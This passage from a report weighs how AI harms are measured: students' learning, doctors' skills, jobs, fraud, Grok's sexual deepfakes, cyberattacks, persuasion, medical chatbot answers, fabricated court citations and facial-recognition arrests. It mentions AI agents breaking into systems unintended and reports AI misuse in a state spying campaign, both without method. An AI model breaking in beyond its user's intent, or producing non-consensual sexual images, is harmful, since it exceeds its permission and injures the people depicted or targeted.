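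The largest estimate of harm comes from the Chinese study in the OECD's monitor, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in one county. In June 2025 the local education authority asked the students in a survey when they had first used AI. The researchers compared the change in each user's scores after they started using AI with the change among students who had never used it. This method, difference-in-differences, doesn't require the two groups to start out equal, but it assumes that their scores would have moved in parallel without AI.

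Within about six months of students starting to use AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their average time per assignment dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, but their monthly exam scores fell by 20%. Most users finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got about the same exam scores as them.

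The study also covers high school and university entrance exams, on which AI users scored about 7% lower on average. The headline losses of 24% and 18% apply only to students who said they had used AI for at least two years.

These effects are suspiciously large. The 20% fall in the monthly exams is 1.4 SD, enough to move an average student in a year group of 100 from the middle to about eighth from the bottom. The figure is this large partly because averages across many subjects vary less than marks in one. The loss in mathematics alone was 0.84 SD, still four times the loss in the Turkish school experiment. Yet the researchers estimate that the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of a student's weekly study time.

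The weakest part of the study is probably its data on when each student started using AI. Teachers told students to check when they had registered for their AI apps, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they did. One group of early users said they had started in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Students who claimed two years of use would have had to start by June 2023, before the launch of Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in the county. Some may have used other tools, but others must have misremembered.

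Random mistakes about dates would make a sudden fall look gradual. It would be more troubling if students whose marks had dropped dated their use of AI from the start of the decline, because this would make AI look responsible for falls that had other causes. Strömberg and colleagues show that falls this large were extremely rare among students who didn't use AI, which is good evidence against coincidence. They also found larger losses among students who reported using AI for more hours a week. AI homework help probably lowered exam scores in this county, but it is much less certain that it lowered them by a fifth. Records from the AI apps would help to settle the question.

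### Losing a skill at work

People who already have a skill may lose it if AI does the work for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. The AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. Once the doctors were used to working with the AI, they found growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it than they had before it was introduced.

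We would expect a lower detection rate if the doctors had come to rely on the AI, but a before-and-after comparison leaves other explanations open. The mix of patients may have changed. Suppose doctors find growths in 30% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If two-thirds of the patients are older in the first period but only a third in the second, the detection rate falls from 25% to 20% even though the doctors are just as good as before. This could easily happen if clinics started to reserve the AI for higher-risk patients, since the patients examined without it would then be healthier. Doctors may also have been busier in the later period, or different doctors may have been on duty.

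Researchers could rule out many of these explanations by following clinics without AI over the same months. If detection rates fell there too, AI probably did not cause the decline. Better still, researchers could switch the AI off on randomly chosen days, so that doctors examined a random selection of patients without it, and compare the results with those of similar clinics that had never had it. A cheaper option is to show doctors the same set of recorded examinations before they start using AI and again a year later, with a comparison group to account for the effect of practice.

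Contractor and Reyes summarise several experiments in other jobs that tested people soon after they used AI, and the results vary. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar set of tools scored substantially worse on a later test than those who learned without it. Senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Customer-support staff also seem to have learned from their AI assistant. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adults solved a workplace problem, some of them with AI, and then had to explain its cause without help. According to Contractor and Reyes, participants with less education kept some of the gains they had made with AI.

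Most of these studies are of people learning something new, so they don't show what happens to an expert who stops practising. The results for patent lawyers suggest that experience may help people learn from AI, perhaps because experienced people can tell when its drafts are bad.

Whether a lost skill counts as harm depends on whether people will need it. Few people with a calculator mind being slow at long division, but a doctor may have to work while the AI is down, and someone has to notice when it is wrong. Bastani and colleagues compare this to flying, where the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so that they could still fly the plane when it failed. If a clinic's AI is reliable and always available, patients may be better off even if their doctors have become worse at working without it. Judging the net effect requires knowing how many growths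 the doctors found with the AI as well as how many they missed without it.

### Effects on jobs

Studies of employment face a further difficulty because people can lose work to AI without ever using it. Three research projects have approached this in different ways.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from a large American payroll company and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found that employment had fallen among young workers in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, relative to older workers and to less exposed jobs. They measured exposure by occupation, so a programmer whose employer bans AI counts as just as exposed as one who uses it all day.

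Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. They defined exposure as actual use by the worker or the workplace, and found little or no effect on pay or hours.

In its main series, the Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States is changing and compares this with earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet. The series doesn't compare AI users with non-users. Its first results, in 2025, showed no clear break after ChatGPT's release.

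All three findings could be true at once. For example, a company with ten junior and ten senior support staff might give the seniors a chatbot and stop replacing juniors who leave, so that only six juniors are left after two years. A payroll study would detect the fall in junior jobs. A comparison of chatbot users with their colleagues might find nothing, because everyone still at the company has the same pay and hours as before, and the four young people it would otherwise have hired don't appear in its records.

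National employment figures could also easily miss the change. Suppose a country has 160 million workers, of whom 1 million are young people in highly exposed jobs. If AI removed a tenth of those jobs, the loss would equal 100,000 workers, or about 0.06% of the workforce. That would be serious for people trying to start a career, but hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the labour market.

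The payroll result could also be partly wrong. Companies may have cut back on young programmers because borrowing became more expensive or because they had hired too many during the pandemic. Comparing young and older workers within the same company helps, since both groups face the same business conditions. But companies often stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, so a downturn can hit the young first even without AI. Researchers could check whether employment of young programmers fell more at companies that adopted AI earlier than at similar companies that adopted it later. This requires data on each company's adoption, which an occupation's exposure score can't provide.

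A fall in employment within an occupation also doesn't show that people are out of work. Some of the young people who didn't become programmers may have found other jobs, at higher or lower pay. Denmark's approach is better suited to this question because researchers can use official registers to follow a person from one employer to the next. But to capture the people most at risk, they would have to start with graduates looking for work instead of people who already have jobs.

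These results date from 2025, when AI systems could complete far less work on their own than they can now, so all of them are weak evidence about what employers are doing at the end of 2026.

### Effects over many years

Few of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens to someone who uses AI for years. The Turkish students took their exam within the same lesson, and the American ones took their second test after a week. In one of the longer follow-ups that Walker and colleagues describe, 85 Brazilian students prepared a presentation, and those who had used ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Walker and colleagues also found no evidence on whether AI can produce lasting gains.

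Small effects could add up, because students need this year's mathematics to understand next year's. They could also fade as people adapt. In the Chinese data, the estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, possibly because students or teachers had learned to use AI better.

Researchers know even less about people who never learn a skill without AI. The Polish doctors could find growths on their own before the AI arrived, and the Chinese teenagers had spent years in school without chatbots. A trainee who has had AI since the first day has no earlier unaided performance to compare against. A hospital could instead give AI to half of its trainees from the start and to the rest after two years, then test everyone without it. An equivalent study of children learning to read and write would last most of their school years, and it would have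 to begin while there are still classrooms without AI for comparison.

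## Measuring fraud, sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks and political manipulation

When a scammer empties someone's bank account, the harm is clear without a randomised trial. It is much harder to find out whether the scammer used AI, and whether the victim would have lost the money even without AI.

Suppose a gang defrauds 100 people a year with emails its members write themselves, then starts using a chatbot to write them and defrauds 120. All 120 are victims of AI-assisted fraud, but AI has added only 20 of them. If the gang still defrauds 100 people but needs half the staff, AI has added no victims. Official statistics are meant to count all victims of AI-assisted fraud, which would be 120 in the first case, but they usually miss most of them.

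In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are "remains limited". The FBI has since published its first figures on crimes that mention AI.

### Fraud

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the public filed 1,008,597 complaints about online crime in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI labelled 22,364 of these complaints (about 2%) "AI related", and they accounted for $893 million of the losses (about 4%). The FBI had not used the label before, so there are no earlier figures to compare these with.

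The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a larger collection of complaints. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) counts 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million, and losses of $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion. It breaks these figures down by type of scam, payment method and how the scammer made contact, but gives no figures for scams involving AI. Four senators complained about this gap in a letter from the Senate Aging Committee (2023). The FTC's and FBI's totals can't be added together, because the FBI passes complaints to the FTC's database.

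The FBI's label means only that a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so it can miss fraud that used AI and include fraud that didn't. A father who wires money after hearing a convincing copy of his daughter's voice may never learn that the voice was fake, in which case his complaint won't mention AI. Winters (2026) told the US Senate in *The AI Deception Machine* that some scammers attract investors by claiming that an AI will trade cryptocurrency for them. A victim of that scam would probably mention AI even if the scammers had typed every message themselves.

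Fraud victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. The FBI explains that AI lets investment scammers quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. The clearest sign of AI would be the number of simultaneous conversations, but each victim sees only their own, and the scammer has the rest of the evidence.

Of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, $632 million was reported in complaints that mention AI. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is surely true of many victims, but the gap can't demonstrate it, because some of the rest must have gone to scammers who didn't use AI.

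People whose complaints mention AI lost almost twice as much on average as other complainants, but the pattern changes within each type of crime, so the overall comparison could easily mislead.

| Type of complaint | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| All types | $40,000 | $21,000 |
| Investment | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Business email compromise | $224,000 | $123,000 |
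| Tech or customer support | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Romance and confidence | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Much of the overall difference comes from investment scams, which cost victims far more than most other crimes and make up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of all complaints. In tech support and romance scams, victims who mentioned AI lost less than average. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. The figure for this crime is based on only 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could account for it.

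The breakdown is also incomplete. The AI-related complaints listed by type of crime add up to only 13,496, about 8,900 short of the total.

Most victims don't complain to the government. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints body. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 adults, 13% of victims said they had reported the scam to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The survey found that 6% of adults had fallen for a scam in 2025. That would be about 15 million people, who lost around $68 billion, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans Lost $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026).

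Some analysts multiply reported losses to make up for missing reports. The campaign group behind the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) uses a multiplier of 7.1:

- $20.9 billion × 7.1 = $148 billion lost to online crime
- $0.893 billion × 7.1 = $6.3 billion lost to AI-enabled fraud

The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". But the FBI's total already includes the AI-related complaints, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148 billion. The multiplier also corrects only for victims who don't complain, not for those who complain without knowing that AI was involved.

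Multipliers like this are very uncertain. There are about 8 victims for every report if 13% of victims report, and about 21 if only 4.8% do. People are probably also more likely to report large losses, so the statistics may miss a smaller share of the money lost than of the victims. The FTC estimated that Americans over 60 alone lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on the method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*.

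The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that there is no single official estimate of the number of scams or the money lost. In April 2025 it asked federal agencies to agree on a definition of a scam and make their data consistent. The FBI and FTC have since raised concerns, including that their legal mandates differ, but the GAO stands by its advice.

None of these figures shows how much fraud AI has added. Winters argues that losses have "exploded" since generative AI became widely available, and compares AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning. The FBI losses he quotes don't show an acceleration, at least in percentage terms:

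| Period | Reported losses | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | $3.5 billion to $6.9 billion | × 2.0 |
| 2021 to 2023 | $6.9 billion to $12.5 billion | × 1.8 |
| 2023 to 2025 | $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion | × 1.7 |

Fraud losses doubled in the two years before ChatGPT's release and have grown slightly more slowly since. AI may still have added a lot to losses, because growth might have slowed much more without it. Winters also cites a finding that AI now writes half of all spam emails. That shows how much spammers use AI, but not whether they rob more people than they did without it.

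An experiment could answer part of this question. Many companies already send their staff fake scam emails as training. They could randomly assign staff to receive emails written by a person or by AI, and compare how many fall for each. This would measure how well each kind of email works, but not how many more emails criminals send once writing them costs almost nothing, which may be the larger effect.

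### Sexual deepfakes

AI's role is usually much clearer in a sexual deepfake than in a scam, because the picture is the evidence. Making or sharing the picture without consent violates the person shown, even if no further harm follows. Researchers measure how often this happens in three main ways, each of which counts something different.

| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
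| Victim surveys | People who say someone made a sexual fake of them | People who never found out or don't want to say |
| Hotline reports | Suspected or confirmed abuse images that reach the hotline | Images that nobody finds, and most images of adults |
| Sampling of outputs | Sexual images that a product made | The number of people shown, and usually their consent |

UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, and Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, have surveyed young people. Surveys are the only one of the three methods that counts victims, and they can find those who told nobody else. But when only a small percentage of teenagers report being victims, a few who misread the question or were joking can make up much of that percentage, as false positives can with OpenAI's detector for suicidal users. A teenager may also not know whether a classmate used AI or ordinary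 photo-editing software.

The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States run the best-known hotlines for child abuse images. Their staff see material that no survey could capture. But one image can lead to many reports, and reports can rise because technology companies have started to search harder. The label "AI-related" needs checking here too, since a company may report old abuse images that it found in data collected for training a model, which is serious but does not mean that AI made the images.

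Complaints to the FBI have similar gaps. Of the 7,239 it received in 2025 about crimes against children, 214 mention AI. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often keep victims of sexual blackmail from coming forward, so the real number is likely to be much higher.

The most detailed estimates come from sampling the output of Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter other people's photos. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before that and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual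 poses.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
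| Share that counted | 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's counts, which allow anyone to repeat its arithmetic. The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, including 101 that appeared to show children. Its published totals imply that Grok posted about 4,621,000 images altogether, so:

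- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
- 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,000 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

The sample was random and large, so sampling error could have shifted the first total by only about 1%. The second total is based on just 101 images, so the same calculation gives a wider range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Those ranges don't allow for images that the CCDH misjudged. It used AI to help sort the images, and even a low error rate matters for something this rare. If the software had wrongly marked 1 in every 1,000 images in the sample as a sexualised image of a child, 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. The software may also have mistaken some teenagers for adults.

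The definition matters more for the larger total. The CCDH counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach photo could qualify. The CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Even so, the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Most of them may have been, but we can't determine that from the CCDH's sample.

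Requests are better evidence about consent than the finished images. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin analysed about 500 posts by people prompting Grok, the Guardian reported, and nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. The sample is small, and applying that proportion to millions of images would be unwise unless the posts were randomly selected.

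Other researchers' counts suggest that the estimates are roughly the right size. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of those people, 81% appeared to be women, which works out at about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's 41%. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour*, 2026). The Times's estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and the CCDH's at about 11,400.

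AI Forensics, which published Bouchaud's study, says that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini. That 2% includes images that were not sexual, so the 92,000 it would give when applied to 4.6 million images can't replace the CCDH's figure of 23,300.

Converting any of these totals into a number of victims requires knowing how often the same person appears. Conger and colleagues mention an older website, Mr. Deepfakes, that at its peak hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people, an average of about 11 per person. The ratio for Grok could be quite different, since its users targeted both celebrities and apparently ordinary people.

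Most of the Grok images would probably not exist without AI. People could already make sexual fakes with photo-editing software or specialised websites, but output rose fourteenfold within days of Musk's post and dropped sharply after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January. If users had been equally willing to use those instead, a free and easy tool would have increased output much less. Some users may have continued in private, because the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where outsiders can't count the images people make.

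Researchers could measure the Grok images mainly because the chatbot posted them in public, but even public data can be hard to get. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the platform, and that the problem there goes well beyond Grok. Musk also sued the CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

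### Cyberattacks

Companies that sell AI are best placed to see how hackers use it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft publish threat reports describing users they have caught misusing their products. Since a company can read what the user asked and what its model replied, a good report can establish that an attacker used AI and for which tasks. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out most of the steps in a spying campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes included false findings.

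Bengio and colleagues relied largely on such reports when they concluded that criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI in real attacks. That conclusion seems safe, but the reports can't show how common these attacks are, because each company can count only the attackers it catches among its own customers. Hackers can also download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no company can watch them. If a company bans twice as many hackers as the year before, there may be twice as many, or its detection may have improved.

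A company also doesn't always learn what happened to the target. Victims know more about the damage but usually can't tell whether AI was involved. The FBI received 10,153 complaints in 2025 in the five categories it treats as cyber threats, including data breaches and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Only 144 of those complaints mention AI, and the 16 of these that involve ransomware list losses of $0.

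That zero does not show that AI-assisted ransomware is harmless, because the FBI's ransomware figures generally leave out lost business, staff time and repair costs, and some organisations report no losses. A hospital that refused to pay the ransom but cancelled a week of operations could appear in the data with zero losses.

Researchers also can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attacks failed. Banks rarely publish failed attempts, and their software blocks many without anyone investigating who was behind them. Some successful break-ins go unnoticed for months, so the count of successes may also be too low. For reasons like these, Mengesha and colleagues labelled AI-enabled attacks on financial firms "unclassifiable" rather than escalating or mitigating.

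How much AI adds to a cyberattack depends a lot on who is using it. A teenager who couldn't previously write a working program may be able to carry out an attack only because a chatbot helped. A government's hackers could probably have broken into the same network without AI, but more slowly, and they might use the time saved to attack other networks. Researchers can test how much AI helps novices by giving some of them an AI system and others only a search engine, then asking both groups to break into a practice network. Such a trial doesn't show whether criminals would choose to carry out these attacks, and it leaves out defenders, who use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

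(These figures concern people who set out to attack someone. AI agents that break into systems when no user intended it are a different problem.)

### Political manipulation

Political manipulation is the only one of the four where researchers have good experiments on AI's effect but hardly any evidence of the final harm. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate it again. A randomly assigned control group talks about something else, so a clear difference between the groups' final ratings shows the chatbot changed people's minds.

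Such experiments consistently find an effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested many models on a large sample of British adults and found that conversations with the models shifted participants' political opinions. The most persuasive models included many factual claims in their replies, and these claims tended to be less accurate than those of other models. Lin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and found that chatbots could also change how people felt about the candidates, though the effect was smaller in the United States.

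These results don't carry over directly to an election. The researchers paid participants, who therefore read arguments they might otherwise have ignored. Real voters also hear from the other side, and a change in opinion can fade before polling day. Somebody who moves from 30 to 35 on a scale of support for a candidate will most likely still vote for the opponent.

Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. In an election with 10 million voters, a covert chatbot campaign that talked to 2% of them would reach 200,000 people. If it persuaded 1 in 50 of those people to switch from one leading candidate to the other, the 4,000 switched votes would move the margin by 8,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. That would decide only an extremely close race, and polls would not detect it, because a typical survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

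Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain looked for signs that AI had changed the results of major elections in 2024 and found none. They would probably have missed a small effect that tipped a close contest, because nobody can rerun an election without the deepfakes. Their finding is better evidence against a large effect, such as a landslide caused by fake videos. It also concerns models that are now more than two years old.

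AI's effect on an election is hard to isolate, even when the election does go wrong. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The campaign relied on influencers and networks of accounts, and the published evidence doesn't establish how many votes it changed or how many of those changed because of AI.

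People who want to deceive voters have plenty of methods besides AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed a collection of political deepfakes from that year's elections. They judged that many weren't meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones could have been replaced cheaply without AI, for instance with a misleading caption or an actor. A count of election deepfakes is therefore weak evidence of how much deception AI has added.

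Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, text written by AI can be as persuasive as text written by people. If it is only as persuasive, replacing a campaign's writers with a chatbot would not make each message more effective. AI would add harm mainly by letting the campaign send far more messages, or hold a separate conversation with every voter, which no staff of human writers could do. To measure that harm, a social network could remove suspected AI campaigns sooner in some randomly chosen districts than in others and compare the official vote counts. But it would have to leave known manipulation online in the other districts during a real election.

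## Measuring errors in medicine, courts, policing and autonomous agents

The number of known errors depends on who is in a position to notice them, as well as on how often the AI gets things wrong. If a lawyer cites a court case that doesn't exist, the other side is likely to point it out, but a parent who gets bad advice from a chatbot about a feverish baby may never find out that it was bad.

### Medicine

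*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. The researchers entered each question on the chatbots' public websites, mostly in late 2024. Doctors graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell short of what a specialist would write, and as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

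Depending on the chatbot, 22% to 43% of the answers were problematic and 5% to 13.5% were unsafe. More than one chatbot suggested giving babies water, which can kill them. GPT-4o recommended gently shaking a child's head to get playdough out of an ear.

Whether an answer is unsafe often depends on the patient. Extra water is sensible for a constipated seven-year-old but dangerous for a newborn, and the test question about constipation mentioned only a "child". The chatbots' most common fault was answering without first asking for information they needed. Some real parents would give the child's age without being asked, so the same chatbot might do better with them than it did in the test.

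Draelos and colleagues calculate that if even 5% of answers were unsafe, chatbots would give patients in the United States over 2 million unsafe answers a month, since 43 million patients there ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month. The estimate assumes one question per person each month, which is probably too low. It also assumes that real questions are as risky as the test questions, which is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose questions that ask for advice and excluded those that only ask for information. The chatbots tested are also about two years old.

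Getting from unsafe answers to injured patients takes three more numbers, none of which the study measured:

injuries = unsafe answers × share that are dangerous for the person asking × share of those people who follow the advice × share of those who get hurt

Suppose the shares are 10%, 20% and 1%. Then 2 million unsafe answers would injure 400 people a month. If each share could be three times as large or a third as large, the total could be anywhere from about 15 to 10,800. Some of these people would have suffered the same harm without a chatbot, since parents gave babies water before chatbots existed.

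Actual injuries are also hard to count because, as Draelos and colleagues point out, hardly anyone will go through a patient's chatbot history after a catastrophe. That leaves anecdotes of both harm and benefit. In one, ChatGPT falsely reassured an elderly man who was having a minor stroke. In another, it sent a man with a dangerous muscle condition to the emergency department and supposedly saved his life.

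It's also unclear how the chatbots compare with doctors. Draelos and colleagues think that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because they know the patient and can see the medical record. This is plausible, but nobody knows the real figure. The researchers could have tested this by asking doctors to answer the same 222 questions and mixing their answers in with the chatbots'. Even then, doctors might be the wrong comparison for people who would otherwise have used a search engine.

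Manufacturers of AI medical devices, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have similar duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These adverse event reports don't require proof that the device was to blame.

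The FDA warns that these reports alone can't establish how often something goes wrong. They don't show how many scans the software read, and they include only errors that somebody noticed. If the software and the radiologist both miss a small stroke, the hospital may never connect the patient's later disability with the software. Babic and colleagues (2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. The hundreds of other devices on the market probably made more mistakes than the reports show.

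Neither the chatbot test, which involved no patients, nor the device reports, which lack a denominator, can show how often errors affect patients. Studies that follow patients can measure this. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that warned them about possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But when researchers asked the patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, helped to run the study.

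Breast cancer screening is easier to study because a missed tumour usually grows until somebody finds it. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. They counted the cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next, which include those the screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the trial is good evidence that the AI did not cause many more missed cancers. The result doesn't apply to chatbot advice, where nobody follows up the patients.

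### Courts

In 2023, a New York court caught a lawyer citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, Mata v. Avianca, is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris. The database covers court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, usually fake citations.

The database had an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor. That is an increase of about five a day, up from fewer than two a day in 2025. Some of the new entries may be older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the true rise could be somewhat smaller.

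Made-up citations in court filings are easier to detect than errors in most other settings. A citation gives the name of a case and where to find it, so anyone with access to a legal library can check whether the case exists. The other side's lawyers have a strong reason to check, and the judge may too. If the case doesn't exist, it is hard to dispute that an error occurred.

Some errors still go unrecorded. Many disputes settle before anyone reads the filings closely, and a judge can ignore a fake citation without writing about it. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, left one lawyer out of its analysis of the lawyers in Charlotin's data because there was no written opinion yet, although judges had questioned the lawyer in court about invented material. It is also harder to spot an error when AI misdescribes a real case than when it invents one, because the checker has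 to read the case.

According to Charlotin's note on the scope of the database, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it does not track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. Calculating an error rate would require the number of AI-assisted filings, which is missing. If people made 1 million such filings between the end of 2025 and October 2026, the 1,472 decisions added in that time would be about 1.5 per 1,000 filings, and if they made 20 million, about 0.07 per 1,000. The pace of new entries has almost tripled since 2025, but the number of AI-assisted filings may have tripled too.

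Tests of legal research software don't fill this gap, because they measure errors per answer, not errors in filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal tools designed to look up real sources hallucinated in 17% to 33% of test answers. A lawyer who checks the answers will remove many of the errors before filing, but one who doesn't may copy several into one document.

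Courts could estimate the share of filings that cite invented cases without knowing who used AI. Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically, and a court could run a similar tool on a random sample of all its filings. This would also catch invented cases that nobody had noticed. A sample from before 2022 would give the background rate, which was probably close to zero. Lawyers have always made mistakes with citations, but they seldom had a reason to invent a case.

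The database is also a poor guide to how much damage fake citations do, because it omits those that nobody catches, and one of those could decide a case. When somebody catches a fake, the usual result is a fine, an embarrassed lawyer and wasted time, which the judges in Bloomberg Government's report complain about.

### Policing

Facial recognition software compares a picture, for example from a security camera, with a large collection of photos and returns the closest matches. Police in Florence, Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after one such match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He is suing the detective, and in November 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).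 The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a woman who spent six months in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that police in North Dakota relied on a facial recognition match without supporting evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

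The software's contribution to such an arrest is fairly easy to show. A woman in Tennessee would hardly have become a suspect in North Dakota if a computer had not picked out her photo. But police decide whether to arrest someone. Osorio's complaint says that his local police department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads, and McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) blames arrests in Florida on police who treated possible matches as sufficient grounds. Two departments with identical software could have very different rates of wrongful arrest if only one of them checks alibis, and laboratory tests of the software's accuracy can't measure that difference.

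A dozen or so known cases across a whole country don't tell us how often searches lead to wrongful arrests. To work out a rate, we also need to know how many searches the police ran and how many wrongful arrests never came to light. The table shows the rate per 100,000 searches, assuming 15 known cases and using invented figures for everything else.

| | Half of wrongful arrests come to light | 1 in 20 comes to light |
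|---|---|---|
| 100,000 searches | 30 | 300 |
| 1 million searches | 3 | 30 |

The highest rate is 100 times the lowest, although both use the same number of known cases. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify this harm, they found that there is no national count of searches to narrow the range.

Probably only a small share of errors come to light. Osorio could show where he had been, but many people have no record of where they were on a particular afternoon months earlier. Someone unable to wait for a trial may plead guilty to a crime they didn't commit, and the police will then count the match as a success. Defendants may also never learn that the police used facial recognition, in which case their lawyers won't know to challenge it.

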